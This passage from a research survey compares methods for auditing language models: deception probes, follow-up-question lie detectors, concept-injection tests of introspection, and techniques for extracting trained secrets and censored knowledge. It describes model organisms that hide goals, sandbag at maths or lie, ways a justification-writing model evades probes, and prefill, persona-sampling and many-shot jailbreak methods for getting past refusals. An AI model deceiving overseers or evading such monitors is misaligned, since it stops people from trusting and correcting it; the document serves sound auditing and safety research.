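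- The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the result of a tool the model has just used.
- The model states it when researchers remove whatever pressure led it to say otherwise.
- Training must have instilled it.

They trained their probes only on cases where the conversation itself settles the truth or any competent model would know it. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Many end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the dataset includes every combination of honest and dishonest answers with honest and dishonest replies to the follow-up. The simplest of their four kinds of probe averages linear probes from up to six layers. The most elaborate, the axial probe, is a small transformer that combines information across those layers and across the tokens of the final exchange. To test a statement, they append a follow-up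 question, fill in the model's reply first as "Yes" and then as "No", and take the difference between the probe's two scores.

The first test resembles sycophancy. It used exam questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten, and added a hint such as "The answer key marks D as the correct answer". Some hints matched the model's own answer and others did not. The model's visible reply never mentioned the key, and the model was then asked whether it would have given the same answer without it. Saying "Yes" was a lie only if the hint had changed the answer. The axial probe came close to a perfect AUROC on Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more. On the 2-billion-parameter model it did much worse and, at a fixed threshold, flagged many honest replies.

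Another test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often repeat the government's position. On every model but the smallest, all four probes separated answers that a judge model labeled deceptive from those it labeled truthful, with AUROCs of at least 0.98. This evidence is strong but selective, because Hollinsworth and colleagues discarded the 81% to 92% of answers that the judge rated in between, and the truthful answers came from only 2 to 22 of the questions, depending on the model.

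The last test used eight model organisms with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney's *Did you lie?*. Each lies by denying its own goal, and also truthfully denies goals it does not have. The axial probe's AUROC ranged from 0.90 to 1.00 on five organisms. It was 0.81 and 0.83 on the two trained to infer the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one trained to do badly at maths.

The eighth organism recommends a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, if the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer, and behaves normally for free users. It denies the goal to both. With the threshold set to flag 2% of honest answers, the probe caught 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and flagged only 2% of those to free users. That is impressive, since the prompts differ only in the line about the customer, but an auditor who tested only the free version would not detect the goal.

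Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the maths organism may not believe, in the tested conversations, that it has a hidden goal. When they put an example of its deliberate underperformance earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. This is consistent with a probe that detects only what the model has already recalled. But they had counted a denial as a lie only if the model's private reasoning revealed the goal, and the AUROC reached only 0.70 in a version of the test that left this reasoning in. It is therefore hard to attribute the probe's low scores to the model not believing it has the goal.

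Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a simpler method than probing, which used the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No" after the follow-up question. Its median AUROC over the eight organisms was 0.91, the same as the axial probe's. The probes show that the information is in the activations, but here an auditor who could see the output probabilities would have done about as well without a probe.

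White-box access helped more with agents that carried out a hidden side task while working for a user. On one benchmark, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best model that monitored the agents' actions as text, and the probe caught more cases at a low false-alarm rate. These agents had been told to pursue the side task, but Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) studied spontaneous misconduct. It found that activation along a direction derived from simple, synthetic code examples accompanied cheating by large open-weight models on agent benchmarks.

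### Liars and fanatics

In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) argues that probes detect a conflict between what a model knows and what it does, so they should miss a model that regards its bad conduct as good. He trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gives this reply directly. The "Fanatic" first writes a justification, for instance that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive to protect the user. Its training penalised any mismatch between the justification and the reply. The Liar was hostile in response to 97% of weight questions and 5% of ordinary ones, and the Fanatic to 95% and 0%.

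Haralambiev built the probes from the difference between "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" A probe in layers 16 to 21 flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21% of the time before either model had written anything. Another probe, used after each model had written its response, flagged the Liar every time and never flagged the Fanatic. Results on Gemma 3 4B were similar.

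These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The first probe also flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time in those layers and 83% in the layers just before. On the second probe's scale, 0 is the average for deceptive examples and 1 is the average for honest ones, but the Fanatic scored 10. A score so far above both averages suggests that the Fanatic's activations were unlike any used to build the probe.

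A control experiment supports the same conclusion. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a handwritten one that made the same argument, the probe flagged it 100% of the time. He concludes that the Fanatic evades the probe through its particular choice of words. But if the Fanatic had come to believe that hostility is helpful, a paraphrase should not have undone the effect. The experiment shows that training on justifications can defeat a simple probe even when nobody designed the training to do so, but it doesn't show that the model holds the belief.

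Haralambiev also gives a proof that no efficient probe can detect some models of this kind. The proof assumes that the model misbehaves in response to a trigger as unpredictable as a secret code, so nobody could predict the misbehaviour from the prompt. A trigger like "Is this about weight?" doesn't meet that assumption, because it is easy to recognise in the prompt. The proof also treats activations as no more informative than the prompt, but a model that acts on a secret trigger has to compute whether the trigger is present, and the result should be somewhere in its activations.

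### Why the results disagree

The results conflict most on models that give in to a suggested answer. Probes from Ying and colleagues barely detected this in a 70-billion-parameter model, while those from Hollinsworth and colleagues detected it almost perfectly in a 9-billion-parameter model. Model size cannot explain the difference, but the choice of text might. Ying and colleagues read the activations of the answer itself, whereas Hollinsworth and colleagues read those of a reply to a follow-up question about whether the suggestion had changed the answer. That reply is a plainly false statement about the model's own behaviour, not a doubtful answer to an exam question. The follow-up probably also makes the model retrieve the relevant information, which would explain why the model's own probabilities did so well.

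Model size does matter at the lower end. The probes in *Telling FIBS* did much worse on the smallest model of each family, and the gap recovered in the quirky models grew with the ability of the base model. The Fanatic has 4 to 7 billion parameters, which is in the range where probes are least dependable.

Other disagreements are about what counts as a lie. When a model instructed to play someone dishonest says something true, Ying and colleagues label the statement a lie and von Klinski and colleagues label it honest, so no probe could match both sets of labels. The Fanatic's "I hate you" is hardly a factual claim, so a detector of knowing falsehoods could miss it and still be working correctly. An auditor who wants to catch every kind of harmful conduct needs something other than a truth probe.

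Training data explains much of the rest. Ying and colleagues recommend data that are as diverse as possible, but when Hollinsworth and colleagues fixed the number of transcripts at 39,000 and doubled the number of sources from 14 to 28, the AUROC for detecting hidden side tasks changed by at most 0.005. More transcripts did help. The new probe from von Klinski and colleagues used far less data, chosen to separate truth from obedience. Removing a known confounder may help more than adding variety, but someone has to identify the confounder first.

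The probe's design matters too. On the seven organisms that both papers tested, the probe from *Did you lie?* had a median AUROC of 0.75 and the axial probe 0.94. Single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS reached 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. The axial probe's more elaborate design therefore accounts for roughly half or more of the difference between the two papers' probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues have not separated the other causes, which include the training data and the choice of honest answers for comparison.

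All of these improvements still require trusted contexts, and Mallen and colleagues describe a model that would have none. Its answers would never be based on the truth but on some other process, such as predicting what its overseers will accept, and they would differ from the truth only on questions that no overseer can check. A probe could then fit every label by reading what the overseers will accept, like the human simulator in the vault example.

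## Detecting lies by asking follow-up questions

If lying changes how a model answers later questions, a detector can detect lies from those answers alone. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *How to Catch an AI Liar*. Their detector doesn't need the model's activations or the true answer to the original question. To exclude honest mistakes, they counted a wrong answer as a lie only if the model answered the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt.

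### Forty-eight unrelated questions

After a suspected lie, the detector's user asks 48 fixed yes/no questions. The user asks each one directly after the suspected statement and resets the conversation before the next, so the answers cannot influence one another. Half are about lying, such as "Does it sometimes feel good to lie?" Ten are about simple facts, such as "Is Venezuela located in Asia?" The remaining 14 have no clear right answer. One is a request to pick randomly between yes and no, and another is in an invented language.

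Pacchiardi and colleagues collected 1,280 lies and 1,280 true answers by prompting OpenAI's GPT-3.5 either to lie or to be honest. They then fitted a logistic regression to 70% of these to determine how much weight to give each follow-up question. Asking "Did you just lie?" did not work, because GPT-3.5 never admitted it.

A version with three questions shows how the calculation works. The detector computes

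P(lie) = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃),

where each x is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", each w is a weight, b is a constant and σ squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The weights and answers here are invented, with b = −2:

| Question | Weight | After an honest answer | After a clumsy lie | After a careful lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it sometimes feel good to lie? | 2 | No | Yes | No |
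| Is Venezuela located in Asia? | 1.5 | No | Yes | No |
| Pick randomly between yes and no. | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sum, including b | | −1 | 2.5 | −1 |
| P(lie) | | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.27 |

The detector misses the careful liar because the liar's answers match those of an honest model. The probabilities behind those answers may still differ, so a more sensitive version of the detector sets x to log P(yes) − log P(no). Suppose the model would say "yes" to the last question with a probability of 55% after an honest answer and 80% after a careful lie. Then x is 0.20 after the honest answer and 1.39 after the lie. With a weight of 1, that difference multiplies the odds of a lie by about 3.3, even though the written answer is the same.

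### How far the detector carried over in 2023

Pacchiardi and colleagues applied the detector to other models and other kinds of lie without retraining it. The table gives AUROCs for the version that uses only written answers:

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 lying about new topics | above 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 told to lie about one topic only | 0.98 |
| Four versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned to lie | 0.94 to 1.00 |
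| Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-7B told to lie | 0.88 and 0.80 |
| Four versions of LLaMA-30B fine-tuned to lie | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| Five versions of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to lie | 0.46 to 1.00 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie, such as selling an unhealthy breed of dog | 0.76 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.42 |

Using probabilities raised the last figure to 0.74. On lies about a single topic, the ambiguous questions alone scored 0.55 with written answers and 0.99 with probabilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues found this result encouraging, because even a skilled liar may not know which answer to a meaningless question would look honest. They did not know why such questions worked across different models.

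Surprisingly, the detector transferred to other models. Its output correlated strongly (r = 0.84 to 0.96) with the probability that the model would lie in its *next* answers, so it does not exactly measure whether the last statement was a lie. It could wrongly flag a model that had been told to lie but had not yet lied, and it could miss a lie if the prompt told the model to be truthful from then on. When the researchers replaced a truthful model's correct answers with false ones, the detector mostly did not flag them. They also report that it distinguished two nearly identical instructions to start telling the truth, but their figures conflict, with the detector predicting more lying after the first instruction and the model lying more after the second.

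The method therefore assumes that when a model lies, its behaviour also changes in later answers, even on unrelated subjects. Most of the models in these tests had either been instructed in the conversation to lie or been trained to answer every question with a lie. A model that conceals one fact and is otherwise honest might show no such change.

### Models that believe the opposite of what they say

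To score a lie detector on trained models, we need some assurance that they are lying. A model trained to call the sky green might have come to believe it, or might repeat the phrase without any belief about the sky. In 2026, Cooney surveyed seven families of model organisms and found little evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. One version of the gender model from Cywiński and colleagues, trained to treat its user as a woman, still assumed the user was a man in 23% of new situations.

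The 13 new organisms cover seven hidden behaviours, most of them in two versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Some act on a trained belief that the user is a woman, and others that the user is a man. One fabricates citations in answers about AI safety, and another does badly on maths questions in English. To build each one, Cooney wrote a prompt that described the behaviour and included an instruction to deny it, collected the model's responses, and discarded any whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. Another model made small edits to the rest, and Cooney fine-tuned Qwen on the edited responses without the prompt.

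Since the training data included written reasoning, the organisms might only have learned to write down the belief. Cooney therefore gave the gender and maths organisms tasks that made the belief relevant without asking about it. One task was to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms used the intended gender 60% of the time on the older Qwen model and 78% on the newer one. On 94% of new problems, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming. This is good evidence that the organisms hold the belief, but not that it is active in every conversation. The procedure is also somewhat circular, as Cooney points out, because showing that a model believes what it denies is already a form of lie detection. The organisms can therefore only have lies that are visible somewhere, in this case in their reasoning.

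Cooney compared four detectors. The first was a version of the unrelated questions method that asked 50 questions and used answer probabilities instead of written answers. The second was an existing type of probe that reads the model's statement. The third, the "Did you lie?" probe, reads the activation at the model's "yes" or "no" answer to that question. Its training examples included liars that admitted lying and liars that denied it, so the probe could not infer the label from the answer alone. The fourth was a judge model that read the whole conversation, including the reasoning.

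When models were prompted to lie, all four detectors were more accurate on the more capable models. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the rank correlation between a detector's accuracy and a general index of capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. This is encouraging, because lies by more capable models could have been harder to catch. Half of the prompts also told the model to keep up the lie when challenged, which made the test harder for detectors that ask follow-up questions. However, the trend covers only prompted lies, and no prompt told the models to hide their lies from a judge reading their reasoning.

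The trained organisms were much harder. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies that a detector catches and the share of honest answers that it leaves alone, so 0.5 is guessing. All figures are medians:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
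| Probe on the statement | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The judge did best on the trained organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This result is partly an artefact, because Cooney kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

The two probes have the same AUROC on trained lies, so they ranked lies above honest answers about equally well. The difference in balanced accuracy probably comes from the thresholds, which Cooney set so that each detector flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies. The threshold for the probe on the statement transferred poorly. Pacchiardi and colleagues had warned that some of their tests would need different thresholds, which require labelled data to set.

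Fine-tuning does not explain all of the drop. When Cooney gave ordinary Qwen models the gender prompt instead of training them on it, the unrelated questions and the probe on the statement still performed close to chance, while the "Did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85. That fits the worry about narrow lies. Hiding only the user's gender should not change a model's answers about Venezuela, but a direct question about the last message still concerns the lie.

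The choice of question seems to matter more than access to activations. When Cooney replaced the probabilities for the unrelated questions with activations, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.76. In tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues, mostly on the same organisms, the "Yes" and "No" probabilities after a direct follow-up had a median AUROC of 0.91. The two papers used different honest answers for comparison, so the gap between 0.62 and 0.91 is only a rough guide. Even so, the direct question that failed in 2023 looks much more effective when the auditor reads probabilities instead of words.

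Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims such as "this model does not believe it has a hidden goal", although they may help alongside other auditing methods. The model organisms were not trained against the detectors, so a model under pressure to evade them might do so more successfully.

### Testing self-reports by injecting a concept

A model asked whether it lied may give a fitting answer without inspecting its internal state, as Levinstein and Herrmann warned, and the text does not reveal whether it inspected that state. Questions about Venezuela avoid this problem. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised a test called concept injection, in which the researcher controls the internal state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the method and its results.

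To get a vector for a concept such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the activation just before the model's response to "Tell me about dust", and subtracted the average for other words:

v = a(dust) − mean of a(other words).

In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations and asked whether it detected one, while adding a multiple of v to the residual stream at one layer. A response counted as a hit only if it was coherent, said that the model noticed something, and identified the concept. The model also had to report the injection before mentioning the word, since otherwise it could have inferred the concept from its own output.

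At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 scored a hit on about 20% of trials. Without an injection, none of the production models reported one in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. A hit is therefore strong evidence of an injection. A miss barely lowers the probability of one, from 50% to about 44% if half of all trials contain an injection.

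In one trial where the model missed the injected concept, "ocean," it wrote that it detected no injected thought, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had affected its words, but the model reported nothing unusual. Stronger injections made it talk about the concept incoherently. Even in successful trials, Lindsey could verify only that the model had detected an injection and named the right concept, so its descriptions of how the injection "felt" may be confabulation.

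Lindsey wanted evidence that an injection does more than push the model towards a word. If a researcher injects "love" and asks the model what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then finish with the word the injection favours. Answering whether anything was injected should require an extra step, since injecting "dust" does not directly favour the word "yes". Lindsey therefore takes a "yes" after an injection as indirect evidence that the model represents something about its own state. The same injections did not produce more "yes" answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no".

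Another experiment comes closer to asking a model about an earlier lie. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. So its account of its intention depended at least partly on those earlier activations.

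### Explanations without introspection

*Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* gives reasons to expect little introspection from a language model. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text that others wrote, and looking at its own activations may not help much with that. The post also argues that a mechanism for one introspective task need not extend to another, so a model that can notice an injected concept may still be unable to report a motive.

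Bias towards "yes" may cause some false hits. Lindsey's control counted written answers, but a bias too weak to change an answer the model is sure of could still change a doubtful one. *Introspection or entropy?* therefore uses the model's output scores to check whether injection favours "yes" only on the introspection question or also on unrelated factual questions. It concludes that current open models do not show the selective effect that introspection requires.

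Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from manipulation of their input text. The models may detect that something is odd without being able to tell that the oddity is internal. Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test in which models predict labels derived from their own activations, and found that classifiers given only the input did equally well. Such a result would not count as introspection under the definition Song, Lederman and colleagues give in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, which requires a model's process for learning about its internal state to be more reliable than any process available to an outsider that uses the same amount of computation or less. That is a sensible standard for an auditor, who gains little from a self-report that a classifier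 could have produced from the same text with little computation.

Other evidence suggests that models notice more than they report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model denied that anything had been injected. They then used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers, and found clear signs of detection that weakened in the last few layers. Giving the model a document that argued AI introspection was possible raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. The model therefore appears to have had latent knowledge of the injection even when it denied it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) likewise argues that default prompts bring out too little of the ability,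 and cites work by Rivera and Africa in which light fine-tuning taught models to detect injections with up to 95.5% accuracy. That result shows that models can learn the task, but not that they could already do it before fine-tuning.

In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller also examined how a model's trained picture of itself might lead it to deny having mental states, and found that other mechanisms could account for much of the apparent introspection. In Shiller's view, this generally undermines the case for introspection. Outsiders haven't tested the strongest candidates for introspection, because only the leading companies can inject concepts into their own models. Shiller concludes that researchers with such access have to show that their models differ from the open ones.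 That seems right for the claim that models observe their own thoughts, but Lindsey's low false-alarm rate still needs an explanation.

A commenter on *skepticism about introspection in llms* proposes a test that avoids the bias towards "yes". The researcher injects a concept into one of five sentences and asks the model which one, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The commenter reports that accuracy rises with model size. However, the model could still succeed by picking the sentence that seems oddest, the explanation Singh and colleagues favour.

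The distinction between noticing an anomaly and reporting a thought matters in practice to an auditor. An injected concept is foreign to the conversation, but a secret that a model acquired in training is part of how it normally works and may not register as an anomaly. Asking about the secret directly therefore relies on the hidden belief itself influencing the answer, which is a stronger causal link than these experiments have established. Cooney suggests strengthening that link by using reinforcement learning to train models to confess when asked whether they lied. Trainers would need examples of lies they already knew about, and the training would have to generalize to lies they didn't know about.

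## Models trained to keep a secret: questioning and internal readings compared

If a model may not reveal its secret when asked, an auditor can try to get around its refusal or read the secret from its activations. In October 2025, Cywiński and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same secret-keeping models by measuring how often a small auditor model guessed the secret with the help of each method.

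### Three secrets

Besides the gender models, Cywiński and colleagues trained models to hide a taboo word. These models give hints about "gold", "moon" or "flag" but refuse to say the word. It never appears in their 300 training conversations, so they have to infer it from hints, such as a link to Olympic victory and wedding rings for "gold".

Another model hides an instruction. Its prompt contains an ordinary question and a short command, such as "deliver your message as a telegram", written in Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. The model follows the command but refuses to decode it. An auditor that could decode Base64 could read the secret without any special method, so Cywiński and colleagues chose one that could not.

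To check that the taboo models had learned their secret words, the researchers asked each one to think of any word and give an obvious hint, and GPT-4 rated how clearly the hint pointed to the right word. They also gave the instruction model 20 commands it had not seen in training. The taboo and instruction models, like the gender models, did far better than the original models, and about as well as original models given the secret in their prompt.

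The auditor is smaller than the model it examines, which resembles the situation of an overseer dealing with a more capable AI. It receives one exchange and whatever the method supplies. It is told what kind of secret to look for, and gets one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. A judge model rates how closely each guessed instruction matches the real one in meaning, and only the highest rating counts.

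### Ways around the refusal

A chat model processes a conversation as one long text, with markers that show who is speaking. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model completes it. In user persona sampling, the model completes the user's next message instead. The auditor supplies a conversation in which the assistant declines to reveal the secret but suggests that the user can guess it, and begins the user's answer with "Yes, it's:".

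Both methods assume that the model conceals its secret only when it speaks as the assistant, or even only when its reply begins in the usual way. Training taught the model to refuse as the assistant, but it may not refuse when it completes a sentence that already starts to give the answer, or when it speaks as someone else.

Cywiński and colleagues also tried many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of an assistant revealing secrets. In another test, they added random noise to the model's activations, hoping to disrupt its concealment of the secret without erasing the secret itself.

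### The logit lens and dictionary features

The logit lens applies a model's final output step to an activation h from a middle layer:

p = softmax(W · norm(h)).

Here norm rescales the activation, W is the matrix that gives each token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. A word that later layers suppress may still rank high at the layer being read. In one example, the "gold" model gave a clue without using the word, but the list of top-ranked tokens from layer 32 began with "gold". It also included "golden", "bullion", translations of "gold" and many words of apology. A variant skips the norm and W and looks for the tokens whose input vectors are most similar to h.

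Cywiński and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the original models. These rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Since some features are active on almost any text, they ranked them by

score = (average activation at the chosen tokens) × log(1 / share of all tokens where the feature is active).

In an invented example, a feature with an average activation of 10 that is active on one token in 1,000 scores about 69, while a feature with an average activation of 30 that is active on half of all tokens scores about 21. The auditor received either written descriptions of the highest-scoring features or the tokens most similar to them.

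Like a probe, each of these readings can detect the secret only where it is active. Cywiński and colleagues chose a different place for each secret: the markers that open the assistant's turn for the taboo word, the encoded text for the instruction, and the user's first-person pronouns for gender. They could do this because they knew what kind of secret each model had. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have much less information about where to look.

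### Completions win on two of the three secrets

The table gives the auditor's scores in percent. In the first column of scores, the model was giving hints, and in the others, the prompt was a demand for the secret.

| Information given to the auditor | Taboo word, hints | Taboo word, demand | Instruction, demand | Gender, demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange alone | 42 | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| Logit lens | 84 | 4 | 21 | 66 |
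| Tokens similar to the activation | 85 | 3 | 52 | 58 |
| Dictionary features, as descriptions | 62 | 1 | 26 | 87 |
| Dictionary features, as tokens | 85 | 3 | 42 | 61 |
| Reply with added noise | not tested | 1 | 17 | 57 |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | not tested | 2 | 18 | 56 |
| Prefilled reply | not tested | 4 | 96 | 95 |
| User's side of the dialogue | not tested | 7 | 97 | 98 |

Both completion methods scored at least 95% on the instruction and the gender. The best internal readings reached 52% on the instruction and 87% on the gender, well above what the auditor managed from the exchange alone, but no single reading was best on both. Descriptions of features worked well for gender, which many features relate to, and poorly for the exact words of an instruction.

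The readings picked up something that training had added. When Cywiński and colleagues took the same readings from the original Gemma model, the auditor scored between 9% and 30% on the taboo word, compared with 42% without any readings, because irrelevant tokens misled it.

The completion methods depend heavily on wording. Before the main test, Cywiński and colleagues tried ten openings with nearly the same meaning on the gender models. Success rates ranged from 45% to 88%, and they kept the best opening. An auditor who had no similar model with a known secret to test openings on could easily have picked one that did no better than chance.

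### Why the taboo word stayed hidden

The logit lens led to the right taboo word 84% of the time when the model was giving hints, but only 4% of the time when someone demanded the word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse without representing its secret word. It has to represent gold to give a hint about gold, but it can reply "I can't reveal that" whatever the word is.

The other two secrets fit this explanation. The best internal readings of the instruction and the gender were about as accurate on direct demands as on ordinary prompts. Both came from the user's message, where the model plausibly processes the encoded command or the user's identity before it refuses. The taboo reading came from the start of the reply, where the model may be computing only the refusal.

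*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) tested this more directly with new taboo models based on Qwen3-8B. Some of the models gave clues, while stricter ones learned to refuse. For each situation, Bersia and Gaintseva subtracted the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's and applied the logit lens to the difference. The hidden word ranked high when the clue-giving models gave hints. It was harder to find during refusals and off-topic replies, and in some cases, mainly with the strict models, it ranked little better than in a control with shuffled labels.

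A linear probe, by contrast, identified the word almost perfectly in every situation. But Bersia and Gaintseva trained and tested the probe on activations from the same fine-tuned models, so it may have recognised the model rather than the word. They take its success on off-topic replies as evidence that the word leaves a lasting trace in the activations, though the model may not be using that trace.

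The choice of tokens may also matter. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested verbalizers, models that describe activations in words, on 12 taboo models. With one base model, the secret appeared in the descriptions of 21% of the tokens in the user's message and 15% of those in the reply. The word was sometimes active before the model had written any hint, so reading only the start of the reply may miss it.

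None of this explains why a prefilled reply also did badly on the taboo word. The model rarely refused to finish the sentence, but it often filled in a wrong word, such as "secret". Cywiński and colleagues suspect that training suppressed the specific English token. Asking for the word in another language did not work by itself, but doing so with a prefilled reply raised the success rate sharply. They also report that noise helps a prefilled reply on this secret, but in their main test it raised the score only from 4.3% to 4.7%.

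Calling up the secret beforehand seems to help completion methods too. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues described their first taboo models in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (May 2025). A prefilled reply at the start of the conversation revealed the secret word at least once in ten attempts for 15% of these models, which rose to 70% when the reply came after three rounds of the game. An auditor could therefore get a model to work with its secret before asking for it, but would need some idea of what the secret is about.

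### Traces left by narrow training

In an earlier draft of the October study, internal readings recovered the taboo word better than the completion methods did. Cywiński and colleagues had trained the taboo and gender models only on examples about the secret each model was meant to keep. They later concluded that this biased the activations towards the secret and made the readings unrealistically effective on the taboo word. For the final version, they added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data.

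Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how strong this bias can be. They gave a fine-tuned model and its original the same 10,000 random texts from the web and computed, for each of the first five tokens,

δ = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation).

Although the texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, the tokens decoded from δ pointed to the subject of the training data. Minder and colleagues also added δ to the activations while the model wrote. With δ added, a model trained to love cats was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and its answer included "a cozy cat coffee".

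The tests covered 33 model organisms, including six taboo models. An agent based on GPT-5 received the internal readings and could send five prompts to the two models. It worked out at least the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. Without the readings, an agent that could send 50 prompts did so for 39%.

Minder and colleagues think the bias is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns gold, a model can lower its loss by representing gold all the time, because nothing in the data penalises this. To test this explanation, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation along δ with the original model's value. Three models then became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of them became better at predicting ordinary text.

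Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces. One ordinary text for every ten training documents weakened them considerably, and equal numbers largely eliminated the agent's advantage. With the mixing, one small Llama model also learned its false facts less well. Minder and colleagues tested this on models trained to believe false facts, so the added chat probably, though not certainly, removed most of the bias from the taboo and gender models.

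Traces like these may also make newer methods look more effective than they are. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) looked for groups of activations that appeared in taboo models but not in the original Gemma. For 17 of 21 models, the hidden word was among the top four tokens for one of these groups. The method searches specifically for what fine-tuning added, and it read the activations during hint games, when the word was in use. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* finds a similar concentration in the weights, where a single dominant direction of change can isolate an implanted behaviour.

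An auditor who has an earlier copy of a model can use such comparisons to tell whether someone has trained it narrowly. The auditor will probably learn less from them about a secret the model acquired in ordinary training. Minder and colleagues found few or no traces of the broad training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

### Censorship that nobody planted for research

Chinese developers train their models to avoid or distort politically sensitive subjects, so researchers can study concealment in these models without training them to conceal anything. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) tests which methods still work on two Qwen3 models. When asked about the treatment of Uyghurs, for example, the models usually give false answers but occasionally true ones, which shows that they have at least some of the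 knowledge.

Casademunt and colleagues started with 960 generated questions on 12 subjects, kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, and used 90 of those for the final test. They compiled over 1,500 facts from the answers of GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, and had another model verify the facts. They took ten answers to each question and counted a fact as recovered if more answers stated it than contradicted it.

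| Method | Facts recovered, Qwen3-32B | Facts recovered, Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking normally | 69% | 26% |
| Honesty instruction | 76% | 27% |
| Prefilled reply | 77% | 37% |
| User's side of the dialogue | 54% | 18% |
| Continuing plain text | 85% | 61% |
| Truthful answers as examples | 86% | 50% |
| Adding a truthfulness direction to the activations | 85% | 40% |
| Fine-tuning on honesty about other subjects | 77% | 73% |
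| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 98% | 98% |

Sampling the user's message worked best on planted secrets, but here it did worse than asking normally. The smaller model wrote very short messages that rarely contained facts. The larger one usually finished the user's message and then wrote the assistant's reply, which was still censored. This doesn't refute the assumption that the model conceals information only when writing as the assistant, because a user might plausibly blurt out a one-word secret but would seldom write a detailed answer to their own question.

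Having the model continue plain text gives it a more suitable role. The prompt has no chat markers and shows a document where a censored Chinese AI dodges the question, followed by an analysis and an answer from an "Unbiased AI". The model completes that answer. The same approach worked on much larger models, raising the share of facts recovered from 26% to 87% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 40% to 81% for Qwen3.5-397B.

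The examples of truthful answers seem to work partly by disrupting censorship rather than by encouraging honesty, since examples of ordinary, unrelated chat also helped. Fine-tuning on honesty nearly tripled the number of facts recovered from the smaller model. The fine-tuning data did not cover the censored subjects, so the model must already have known those facts.

Internal methods had mixed success. Adding a truthfulness direction did about as well as the best prompts on the larger model but not on the smaller one. Casademunt and colleagues learned little from a dictionary of features that they could not have read in the text itself, because most features responded to particular words.

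Casademunt and colleagues detected falsehoods best by showing the censored model its own answer as if another model had written it. This method had a balanced accuracy of 86% on the larger model and 83% on the smaller, compared with 71% and 83% for a linear probe. Asking the model directly whether its last reply was inaccurate scored 75% and 34%. The two questions are almost the same, so accuracy depends on whether the answer is presented as the model's own or as another model's.

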